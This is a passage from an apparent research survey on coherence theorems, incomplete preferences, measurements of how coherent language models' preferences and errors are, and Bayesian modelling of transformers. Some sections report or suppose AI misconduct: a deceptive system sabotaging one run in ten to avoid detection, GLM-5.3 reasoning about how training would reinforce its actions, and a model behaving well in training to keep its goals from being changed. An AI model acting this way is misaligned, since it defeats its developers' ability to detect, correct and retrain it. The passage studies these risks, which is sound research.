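The prediction that an AI system will maximize expected utility is therefore empty unless someone limits what its utility can depend on. If the academic's utility depends only on the final contract and the money left, no utility function makes the $60 circle optimal. Gustafsson imposes such a limit by treating two outcomes as the same whenever it would be irrational to care about the difference. That is a standard for rational preferences, and a trained network's preferences might not meet it. Richard Ngo broadly agrees with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), although he later came to doubt the definitions he had used.

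Grace replies that a coherence argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any behaviour out. She also argues that coherence depends on both an agent's behaviour and its actual preferences. In her example, an assistant bot agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could explain this as coherent by supposing that the bot likes agreeing to offers. But if the bot wants a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to correct itself. Its developers also have a reason to change it, and more consistent competitors have an advantage.

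Grace expects such corrections to leave a system close to where it started. A trader that is indifferent about buying red balls at any price between 10 and 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. It would waste less and pursue its goals more forcefully. Grace does not know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

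Her reply makes Yudkowsky's conclusion more plausible, but it is less useful for predicting a network's internals, because the pressure she describes acts mainly on systems that already contain something like preferences. A selection theorem would have to derive that part of the structure.

### Options that an agent cannot compare

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function fits it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, even though the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

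An agent with this gap might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Its preferences allow both swaps but require neither. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it could then keep the album but not trade it for the egg minus a dollar.

Thornley argues that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. The rule could require this only if every remaining option were worse than something the agent had turned down, and an agent with foresight would have avoided that position.

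Gustafsson had already designed a pump that makes such an agent pay. The agent holds the egg, and accepting any of these offers ends the negotiation:

1. pay $1 and keep the egg;
2. pay $2 and keep the egg;
3. swap the egg for the album;
4. pay $1 and swap the egg for the album.

At the fourth offer, the agent might choose either way, so if it declines the third offer, it risks getting the album minus $1 and cannot get anything it prefers to the album. A cautious agent therefore accepts the third offer and takes the album. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again the agent might choose either way. If it declines the first offer, it risks paying $2 instead of $1, with no chance of getting anything it prefers. A cautious agent therefore pays $1 at the start, even though it could have kept the egg for free.

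Thornley's rule blocks this pump. An agent that has refused to pay $1 for the egg will not later pay $2, and one that has refused the album will not later pay $1 extra for it. The rule does this by making the agent's choice depend on options that are no longer available, which violates separability. Gustafsson considers that irrational because such options are sunk costs. But a developer could still build a system that follows the rule, or training could produce one. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the standard form of independence rely on completeness, so as they stand they don't apply to such a system.

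The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), likewise concludes that the argument from avoiding exploitation to expected utility fails, but he thinks examining it helps show how to model advanced AI systems.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal version of the defence. At each step, Petersen's agent rules out any available plan that is worse than another available plan. It also avoids any plan that was worse than one available earlier. Petersen proves that this agent is never forced into a sure loss and never reaches one through arbitrary choices. The proofs cover agents that replan at every step and agents that predict their own later choices. They extend to chance events, but for agents that replan, the odds must not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. The theorems show that a competent agent can have incomplete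 preferences, but not that training tends to produce such an agent.

### Committees that make deals

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth suggests modelling an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member has a utility function, and the committee accepts a trade only if no member loses by it. Suppose one member values the egg at 10 and the album at 4, the other values the egg at 4 and the album at 10, and both value a dollar at 1. Then one member will veto any swap between the egg and the album, even if it comes with an extra dollar. Wentworth compares this to an idealized market, where people trade until no further deal benefits everyone involved. Such a market is efficient, but in general no single utility function describes it.

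Robert Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) supports the committee picture mathematically. If we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utilities represents the agent instead of a single one. The agent prefers one option to another when the first scores higher on every expected utility in the set.

Suppose the committee's two members compare two gambles on a coin flip. The first gives the egg on heads and the album on tails. The second gives the album plus $1 on heads and the egg plus $1 on tails. Both members value the first gamble at 7 on average and the second at 8, but however the coin lands, they will disagree about which gamble turned out better. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that an agent with incomplete preferences must prefer the second gamble, because it offers the same chances of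 the egg and the album, with $1 added to each. Under the rival principle, the agent may choose the first, because it is certain not to get something it likes less than what the second would have given.

The members can also gain by giving up their vetoes. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences therefore tends to play dominated strategies. Suppose the committee will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One raises the first member's utility by 6 and lowers the second's by 2, and the other does the reverse. With vetoes, the committee refuses either offer. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever one comes, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. The committee then treats these offers as a single agent maximizing the sum of the two utilities would. Such deals give the committee preferences between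 options it previously could not rank.

Petersen disputes this. An agent that plans ahead can choose the better plan at the start without changing its preferences. Petersen likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean the mule has come to prefer hay. Petersen also proves that an agent that does not know which options will turn up always keeps some gaps in its preferences, and that its choices fill none of them if no new options appear.

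The distinction matters if developers want an agent to keep its gaps. Thornley wants this because he hopes to use the gaps to build agents that allow people to shut them down. The distinction matters less for predicting behaviour within a known set of offers, because an agent that settles on a plan for all of them can act much like a utility maximizer from then on.

### From choices to what the network stores

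Even an agent with complete preferences need not contain a utility function. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If Robert cannot save more lives by moving money between projects, his decisions fit a consistent price per life, apart from complications with large projects. But he may never have thought of a price. His choices may also fit more than one. If he accepts every project that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every project above $600,000, and has no options in between, his choices fit both $510,000 and $590,000. Researchers who try to infer an AI system's goals from its choices face the same ambiguity.

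Completeness does not require a stored ranking either. Gustafsson compares preferences to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing a table of sums. But a utility function for 100 outcomes needs only 100 numbers, while a list of choices between every pair has 4,950 entries. Limited capacity might therefore push a network towards something like utilities, but it might equally favour a few rules of thumb that produce the same choices. Either result would come from limited capacity, which the coherence theorems do not involve.

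The theorems also don't require an exploiter to appear during training. Gustafsson explicitly does not assume that money pumps are likely, because one possible case is enough to show that a preference is irrational. For a trained network, how often a weakness is exploited matters a great deal. A weakness that costs $60 in one training episode out of a million adds only $0.00006 to the average loss, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove it.

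When training penalizes inconsistent choices, it usually does so through the score. Suppose a system earns 3 points for contract A, 2 for B and 1 for C. If it chooses C over A, it loses 2 points in that episode, whether or not anyone exploits it through a cycle of trades. A system with low regret therefore already chooses mostly consistently wherever the score clearly distinguishes between options. Coherence arguments could add a prediction about choices the score doesn't cover, but the pressure to be consistent there would have to come from self-correction or competition after training.

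Some training objectives even reward incoherence. A network trained to predict how people answer Allais's two questions minimizes its log loss by reproducing the inconsistent pattern in their answers. We therefore have to measure how coherent a language model's own preferences are.

Coherence also takes computation. If Robert has 40 projects to choose from, there are about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, and searching them all might use more resources than it saves. If he stops at a good combination, he may save a few fewer lives than he could have, and the argument no longer guarantees that a single price fits his choices.

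The complete class theorem has an approximate version for agents that can randomize. If no alternative beats an agent's policy by more than a certain margin in every state at once, then under some probability distribution the policy's expected utility is within that margin of the best. In the coin bet, calling heads or tails at random beats passing by $0.50 on average in both states, and no policy beats passing by more than that in both. If heads has a probability of 0.5, passing is $0.50 worse in expectation than the best bet. An observer can therefore describe an agent that always passes as an approximate maximizer that gives heads a probability of 0.5, even if the agent has no belief about the coin.

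## How coherent the preferences and errors of language models are

Coherence arguments describe the preferences of an agent that wastes nothing, but whether training produces such preferences is an empirical question. Some researchers have asked language models which of two outcomes they prefer, over many pairs, and checked whether one utility function fits each model's answers. The fit was better for more capable models. Others have given a model the same task repeatedly and checked whether it fails in the same way each time. The effect of model size on this consistency was mixed, and errors became less consistent the longer the models worked.

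### A ranking of 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled repeatedly, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they queried only some, favouring pairs where the model's preference was close and outcomes they had rarely compared.

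They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and chose these numbers to fit the recorded choices as well as possible under the formula

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the kayak has an average utility of 1.0, a horse has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18, the fraction is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, and the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. This utility function can depend only on the outcome, so it can fail to fit the model's choices, unlike the utility functions that fit any behaviour.

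Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in the preferences of more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a cycle, a model might prefer a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

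One of their results is evidence against the ideal. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, and found that larger models discount the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. Suppose a model divides the value of money n months away by 1 + 0.1n. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which it values at only $982. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, because it values them at $470 and $455. If it still discounts the same way a year later, it will reverse the second choice, and a trader could charge it once to swap the $1,000 for the $1,080 and again to swap back.

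Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the models' activations as they processed its description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. The activations therefore contain much of the information in the models' ranking of outcomes, but this does not show that the models use it to choose. Much of the probes' success might come from a general representation of how good or bad a description sounds.

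The utilities of different models also became more similar as the models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect comes from overlapping training data. If so, these models are coherent largely because they learned similar values from similar text, and the pressure to avoid losses, which coherence arguments describe, may have contributed little.

### What a forced choice can hide

Averaging over the two orders removes any overall bias towards the first option, but it also hides how much the order matters. A model that picks the kayak every time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second gets the same score as a model that picks it 70% of the time in either order. A model that always answers "A" appears indifferent between all outcomes. Larger models appear more decisive, which could be partly because they favor one position less.

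The format also prevents a model from answering that two options are incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an even split between two options could mean either indifference or a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Adding a dollar to one option would help distinguish indifference from a gap.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the wording of their questions affects the measured utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the option labels and put long software logs before the questions. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. These correlations compare averages, so many close choices could still have flipped between versions.

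*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. Accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 100% across the 28 combinations of model and subject. Average accuracy was highest for religions (98.6%) and lowest for policies (92.1%). The models differed little. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 93.6% and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.4%, so accuracy on this measure may have stopped rising with capability. But the paper reports a "utility-behavior gap", in which the models' stated preferences failed to work as incentives. A good fit to stated choices is therefore weak evidence that a model will work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

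According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), even the stated choices do not come from one ranking. The paper finds cycles that no single ranking can explain, and shows that a mixture of several rankings often predicts new choices better. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random:

- kayak, horse, parrot;
- horse, parrot, kayak;
- parrot, kayak, horse.

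Each ranking is coherent, but the model chooses the kayak over the horse, the horse over the parrot, and the parrot over the kayak, each two times in three. This resembles Wentworth's committee, except that one member decides at a time and no member has a veto. Such a cycle is compatible with 94% accuracy, because a single ranking can predict the many pairs on which the members agree.

Utilities are harder to fit when models answer with amounts instead of choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, that person should be indifferent between the lamp and the clock plus $20. Ford and colleagues compared such answers with the closest self-consistent utility function and concluded that no single function summarizes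 them faithfully. The judgments concern someone else's preferences, so they provide little evidence about a model's own. But they show that a model can rank options consistently without assigning them consistent numerical values.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Many alignment researchers worry about a capable system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, consider another possibility, that a system's failures differ from one attempt to the next and serve no goal at all. They give a model the same task about 30 times and split its error into two parts:

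error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model always fails in the same way.

Suppose three coding agents each attempt a task with two unit tests, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Agent | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
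|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Erratic | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mostly reliable | 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The first two agents fail equally often, but only the second fails unpredictably. The third rarely fails but has the highest error-incoherence. On a single test that an agent passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence equals p. High error-incoherence on a set of tests therefore means that most failures occur on tests the agent often passes.

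Hägele and colleagues used this version for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. They used a related formula based on log loss for MMLU and for GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. They also asked models about safety-relevant behaviour, such as whether they would accept being switched off. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in summer 2025, so the results do not cover current models.

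On all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the number of reasoning tokens or actions. This could be partly because models reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The pattern would then be a property of the questions and would not be evidence about the models.

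By contrast, deliberately giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it more, because averaging shrinks the variance but not the bias. Averaging the erratic agent's results over four attempts, for example, would reduce its variance from 0.25 to 0.0625 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent cannot average over attempts in this way if its actions are irreversible.

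### Larger models and a trained optimizer

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 32 billion weights, reasoned about them. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although the rise was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions.

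A rise in error-incoherence on hard questions need not be a bad sign, because a model can become less consistent when it starts to get some answers right. A small model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. If a larger model gives the right answer half the time and that same wrong answer otherwise, the pass-or-fail version of the measure rises to 0.5.

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. They then ran each trained transformer from 4,096 starting points for 2,048 steps, using its own predictions. Larger transformers ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers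 learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

The result depends on what counts as variance. These transformers always output the most likely token, so the same starting point always leads to the same end point, and all the variance comes from differences between starting points. If a transformer always stops one unit short of a target at zero, whether it approaches from the left or the right, its end points are −1 and +1. These average to zero, so the measure attributes the whole error to variance even though the transformer makes the same mistake each time.

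### What the measure says about goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, argues that the technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model whose error is tiny but almost entirely variance counts as highly incoherent, yet could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. The post also argues that error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments, and that the small transformers' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

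Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the effect of model size is mixed but that the effect of task length is "extremely robust". He also argued that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently reach an outcome its developers did not want. That is true if the system acts deceptively in every run. If it sabotages one run in ten to avoid detection and passes the other nine, its measured error-incoherence is 0.9. Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post and adopted the narrower term "error-incoherence". They also acknowledge there that their method needs tasks with a defined right answer, which limits what they can measure about hidden or open-ended goals.

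The objection about ability seems right for much of the data. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a mistaken belief about chemistry, so bias on GPQA is poor evidence of a misaligned goal. Variance can have several causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that a model may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values for the situation. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should correct only the first of these failures. The post predicts that this would fix most errors on long tasks, but does not test this prediction.

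### Why the two results are compatible

Utility Engineering and The Hot Mess of AI do not conflict, because they measure different things. Utility Engineering averages a model's answers before fitting utilities, which removes much of the variation that The Hot Mess of AI measures. A model that chooses one option in 80% of samples has a clear preference by Utility Engineering's method. If that option is the correct answer to a two-option question, variance accounts for 80% of the model's error by the method in The Hot Mess of AI.

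The two studies also tested models under different conditions. Mazeika and colleagues required one-letter answers, while Hägele and colleagues found the least consistent errors after long reasoning. The safety questions come closest to combining the two, since they ask about preferences and let the model reason first. Hägele and colleagues give an extreme example, a question about being disconnected on which Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. A model can thus have a stable average ranking over hundreds of outcomes and still be unpredictable on a particular choice.

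*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a utility function together with a rule for errors. Under this rule, a language model usually favours options with higher utility but sometimes lapses and picks at random. With two options and a lapse rate of 10%, a language model with an overwhelming preference would still choose the preferred option only 95% of the time. The paper fits the utility function and error rule to choices from fifteen economic tests and compares the resulting preferences with those inferred from strategic games. A match would be better evidence of a stable utility function than a good fit to one kind of question.

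### Reasoning about future training

Neither measure shows whether a model tries to keep its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. But this was also a stated preference, and the researchers did not observe models resisting such changes.

More recent evidence comes from models' written reasoning. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from standard evaluations by the safety organization Apollo Research. The model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make it more likely later, and took this into account when deciding how to act. The researchers had not prompted this reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training. In these examples, the model seemed to be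 protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals from being changed.

This resembles the self-correction that Grace describes, since a system that reasons this way could influence how consistent its successors are. But Højmark and Newman suspect that the reasoning grew out of the model's habit of working out what would earn reward during reinforcement learning, so their examples do not establish that GLM-5.3 has a stable goal of its own. OpenAI describes similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. That model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes went ahead after considering that training might reinforce it.

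## How architecture and training change the Bayesian solution

Nobody can calculate how an ideal agent would answer most of the questions in those tests of language models, so it is hard to say how far a model falls short or why. For small networks trained on artificial data, researchers can calculate the Bayesian solution exactly, compare it with what a network learns, and trace the difference to a feature of its architecture or training.

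### Adding up evidence in parallel

The exact belief update is sequential. To update on the third token, an observer needs the belief after the second, which depends on the first. A transformer's attention layer instead processes all earlier tokens at once. At each position, an attention head takes one vector from every token so far, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. In the first layer, a token's vector depends only on that token and its position, so it cannot reflect the belief after the tokens before it.

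Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derive the belief that such a layer can compute. They start from π, the belief without any evidence, and add a separate correction for each token:

constrained belief = π + Σₛ [P(current state | token at position s) − π]

Each correction is the shift that a token would cause if the observer had seen nothing else.

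The data came from Mess3, the process with three hidden states, where beliefs about the current state form a fractal. In one version, the hidden state moves to each of the other two with probability x = 0.15, and the resulting state then emits its own token with probability 0.6. Without evidence, each state has probability 1/3. A single A raises the probability of A's state to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. Because the hidden state can move, each further step multiplies this correction by 1 − 3x = 0.55. After AA, the constrained belief in A's state is 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.55 × 0.267 = 0.747.

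| History | Exact probability of A's state | Constrained version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AA | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| AB | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| ten As | 0.818 | 0.924 |

The constrained belief is too confident when a token repeats. Before the tenth A, an exact observer already gives A's state a probability of 0.600, and that A raises it by 0.218. The constrained update adds the full 0.267 every time. If each state emitted its own token with probability 0.85, the sum would reach 1.13 after two As, which is too large to be a probability.

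Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-layer transformers, in which a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately after attention. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the exact belief geometry. It closely matched the constrained beliefs when the own-token probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, and less closely outside that range. The perceptron then transformed this fractal into the exact one. A researcher who examined only the activations after attention would therefore not have found the exact geometry.

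The attention weights also matched the formula. They hardly depended on which tokens were present, and they shrank by a factor of about 0.55 with each step back. The vectors pointed in three directions, one for each corner of the triangle of beliefs. Attention weights at each position have to sum to 1, so the first token receives an unusually large share at the second position, where the weight is split between only two tokens. As expected, the first token's vector was shorter, which compensates for the extra weight.

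The formula also implies that a network needs a second attention head to model some processes. If x is 0.5, the hidden state changes at every step and 1 − 3x is −0.5. An A one step back is then evidence against A's state, and an A two steps back is evidence for it. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot alternate between adding and subtracting. Networks with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry and made worse predictions. In networks with two heads, one head supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the geometry matched again.

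### Splitting a belief into parts

*Transformers learn factored representations* examines what happens when the exact belief is very large. The data come from five hidden processes running side by side, three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk. At each step, every process emits a symbol, and the five symbols together determine one of 432 tokens. The network receives only the token, with no indication that it combines five symbols.

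The belief about each of the five processes is a vector of three probabilities. A joint belief assigns a probability to every combination of states, so it has 3⁵ = 243 entries, which vary in 242 dimensions because they must sum to one. Five separate beliefs vary in only two dimensions each, or ten in total. If the processes are independent, the separate beliefs contain the same information as the joint belief. An observer who assigns probability 0.8 to a state of one process and 0.7 to a state of another can multiply them to get 0.56 for the combination instead of storing it.

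Capturing 95% of the variation in the network's activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. A joint belief would have needed 135 by the same measure. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint belief, but networks with 480 dimensions also learned the factored form. So did a network trained on a chain of processes, where each process's rules depended on the symbols from the earlier ones. Despite this dependence, an observer who has seen the token can still keep a separate belief about each process.

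Part of this preference may come from the network's output step, which is linear in the log probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the ideal log probabilities for these five independent processes vary in at most 12 dimensions, which favours a factored form in the layer just before the output. However, the input vectors for the tokens were already factored. They also varied mainly in about 12 dimensions, which separated the tokens by their hidden symbols.

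A further experiment replaced some tokens with random ones so that factoring would make predictions less accurate. An observer then does not know whether a token is genuine, and this uncertainty links beliefs that would otherwise be independent. Suppose a genuine token would raise the probability of a certain state from 0.5 to 0.9 in each of two processes, and the observer gives the token an even chance of being genuine. The probability that both processes are in those states is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53. Each state alone has a probability of 0.7, and multiplying these gives only 0.49. Separate beliefs omit this correlation, which would improve later predictions.

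The networks still learned the factored form first. At every noise level up to 50%, their activations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activations stayed close to that form when noise was 5% or less, but with more noise they gradually expanded into more dimensions, and the networks' predictions improved. Researchers who examined the same network at different points in training could therefore find different kinds of beliefs, with the earlier ones further from the ideal.

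### A finite set of tasks

Minimizing log loss or squared error over a finite set of training tasks should produce a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only those tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found transformers that learned a different predictor.

Each of their tasks was a linear regression problem defined by a hidden vector of eight numbers. The network received up to 16 examples with noisy targets and predicted each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of vectors from a normal distribution and trained the network only on those. They then compared it with two Bayesian predictors, one with a prior over the training vectors and one with a prior over the whole normal distribution. The second is equivalent to ridge regression, a form of linear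 regression that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Wurgaft and colleagues call such predictors memorizing and generalizing, respectively.

A case with one number per task shows how the memorizing and generalizing predictors differ. Suppose the training tasks are lines through the origin with slopes of 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the test line has slope 0.3. After a noiseless example at (1, 0.3), the memorizing predictor estimates a slope of 0.83 and the generalizing predictor 0.24. With more examples, the memorizing estimate approaches 1, because its prior includes only the slopes 1 and −1, while the generalizing estimate approaches 0.3.

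With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, they moved towards the generalizing one and did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks. A sharper change occurred between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, more training data per task moved the transformers towards the memorizing predictor, while above it, more data moved them towards the generalizing one, even though the memorizing predictor would have had a lower training loss.

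Raventós and colleagues tested whether imprecise storage of the training tasks, caused by limited network capacity, could explain this result. They blurred the memorizing predictor's prior, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the transformers still outperformed it. Capacity did affect the threshold, which was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer and rose when layers were added. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

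### A trade between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the change as a competition between the two predictors during training. After N training steps, their formula for the odds of the memorizing predictor over the generalizing one is

log odds = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data with standard software. The memorizing predictor needs a list of all the training tasks, so its compressed file grows with the number of tasks. The researchers fit γ, α and an exponent β to the networks' behaviour, and they raise the file sizes to the power β before taking the difference. They then convert the log odds into a probability and use it to mix the two predictors' outputs.

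Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.01 and ΔK is 10. After 640,000 steps the log odds are 8 − 10 = −2, which gives the memorizing predictor a weight of 12%. Its weight rises to 50% after a million steps and 88% after 1.44 million. The network therefore generalizes first, because the generalizing predictor is simpler, and later loses some of its ability to handle new tasks. If more training tasks double ΔK, the weight doesn't reach 50% until four million steps. More tasks also make the two predictors more alike, and if this halves ΔL as well, reaching 50% takes 16 million steps. A network trained on many tasks may therefore keep generalizing throughout any practical training run.

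The researchers tested this on regression, a classification task and draws from urns, using 72 combinations of settings with 11 training runs each. The weights from the formula correlated at 0.98 or more with the networks' measured position between the two predictors. The formula also matched networks at task counts and training times left out of the fit. Networks with wider perceptrons memorized more and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty. This is broadly consistent with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network.

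The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues extended training to two million steps and saw the networks keep approaching the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues object that this leaves out the distance to the memorizing predictor. In their own regression runs, networks above the threshold moved closer to both predictors, but approached the memorizing one faster. They infer that such networks would memorize if trained long enough. Both sets of measurements can be right, since a network can approach two predictors at once. The disagreement is about much longer training, which neither group carried out. Under the formula, the switch to memorizing could take practically forever if the two predictors make nearly the same predictions.

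### Which functions training finds

The formula assumes that training favours simple solutions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that this bias exists before training, because random weights tend to produce simple functions. If so, training could arrive at simple solutions by picking more or less at random among the weights that fit the data.

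Mingard and colleagues tested this by comparing gradient descent with the Bayesian posterior over functions. Their networks labelled handwritten digits as odd or even, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They treated each way of labelling the test images as a different function, so about 1.3 × 10³⁰ functions fit the training set perfectly. They trained the network a million times from different starting weights and drew a million functions from the posterior, which they approximated with a mathematical model of very wide random networks.

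The training runs and the draws from the posterior had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the runs and 99.96% of the draws. A given function's frequencies in the two samples usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was slightly higher for gradient descent (1.88%) than for the posterior draws (1.61%), and the choice of optimizer and batch size shifted the frequencies a little. To a first approximation, the prior built into the architecture determined which functions training found.

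This is a correlation across functions, but a later experiment manipulated the prior directly. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on functions from seven binary inputs to one binary output, using half of the 128 possible input combinations as training data. They weakened the bias towards simple functions by increasing the spread of the initial weights, without changing the architecture or the training method. These networks still fit the training data perfectly but made many more errors on the other input combinations when the target function was simple.

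Their prior still strongly favoured simple functions, making the simplest an estimated 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the probability of a single function has to halve with each bit to keep complex functions from dominating. Only the networks with the usual spread of weights came close to this.

None of this shows that a trained network contains a belief state. The posterior describes a large collection of training runs, and each network is a single draw from that collection. If the posterior gives a 70% chance that an ambiguous digit is even, about 70% of training runs would produce a network that classifies it as even, but no individual network needs to represent the 70%.

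The comparison also ignores how a network computes its function, so the counter and the recorder of coin tosses would count as the same function. A bias towards simple functions could help explain why a network learns a general rule for updating on evidence before it learns a long list of tasks. This bias does not determine what the network stores while applying the rule.

### Predicting in advance or fitting afterwards

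Corrections like these can make the Bayesian description fit almost any result. An observer whose prior contained only the distribution implied by a network's next-token predictions would make the same predictions, so every such network is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The coherence arguments had the same problem with utility functions. Raventós and colleagues call some transformers non-Bayesian, but Wurgaft and colleagues add a preference for simplicity and describe the same transformers as Bayesian. They argue that the useful question is under what assumptions a network is Bayesian. Researchers can use the answer to make predictions only if they settle the assumptions before they look at the network.

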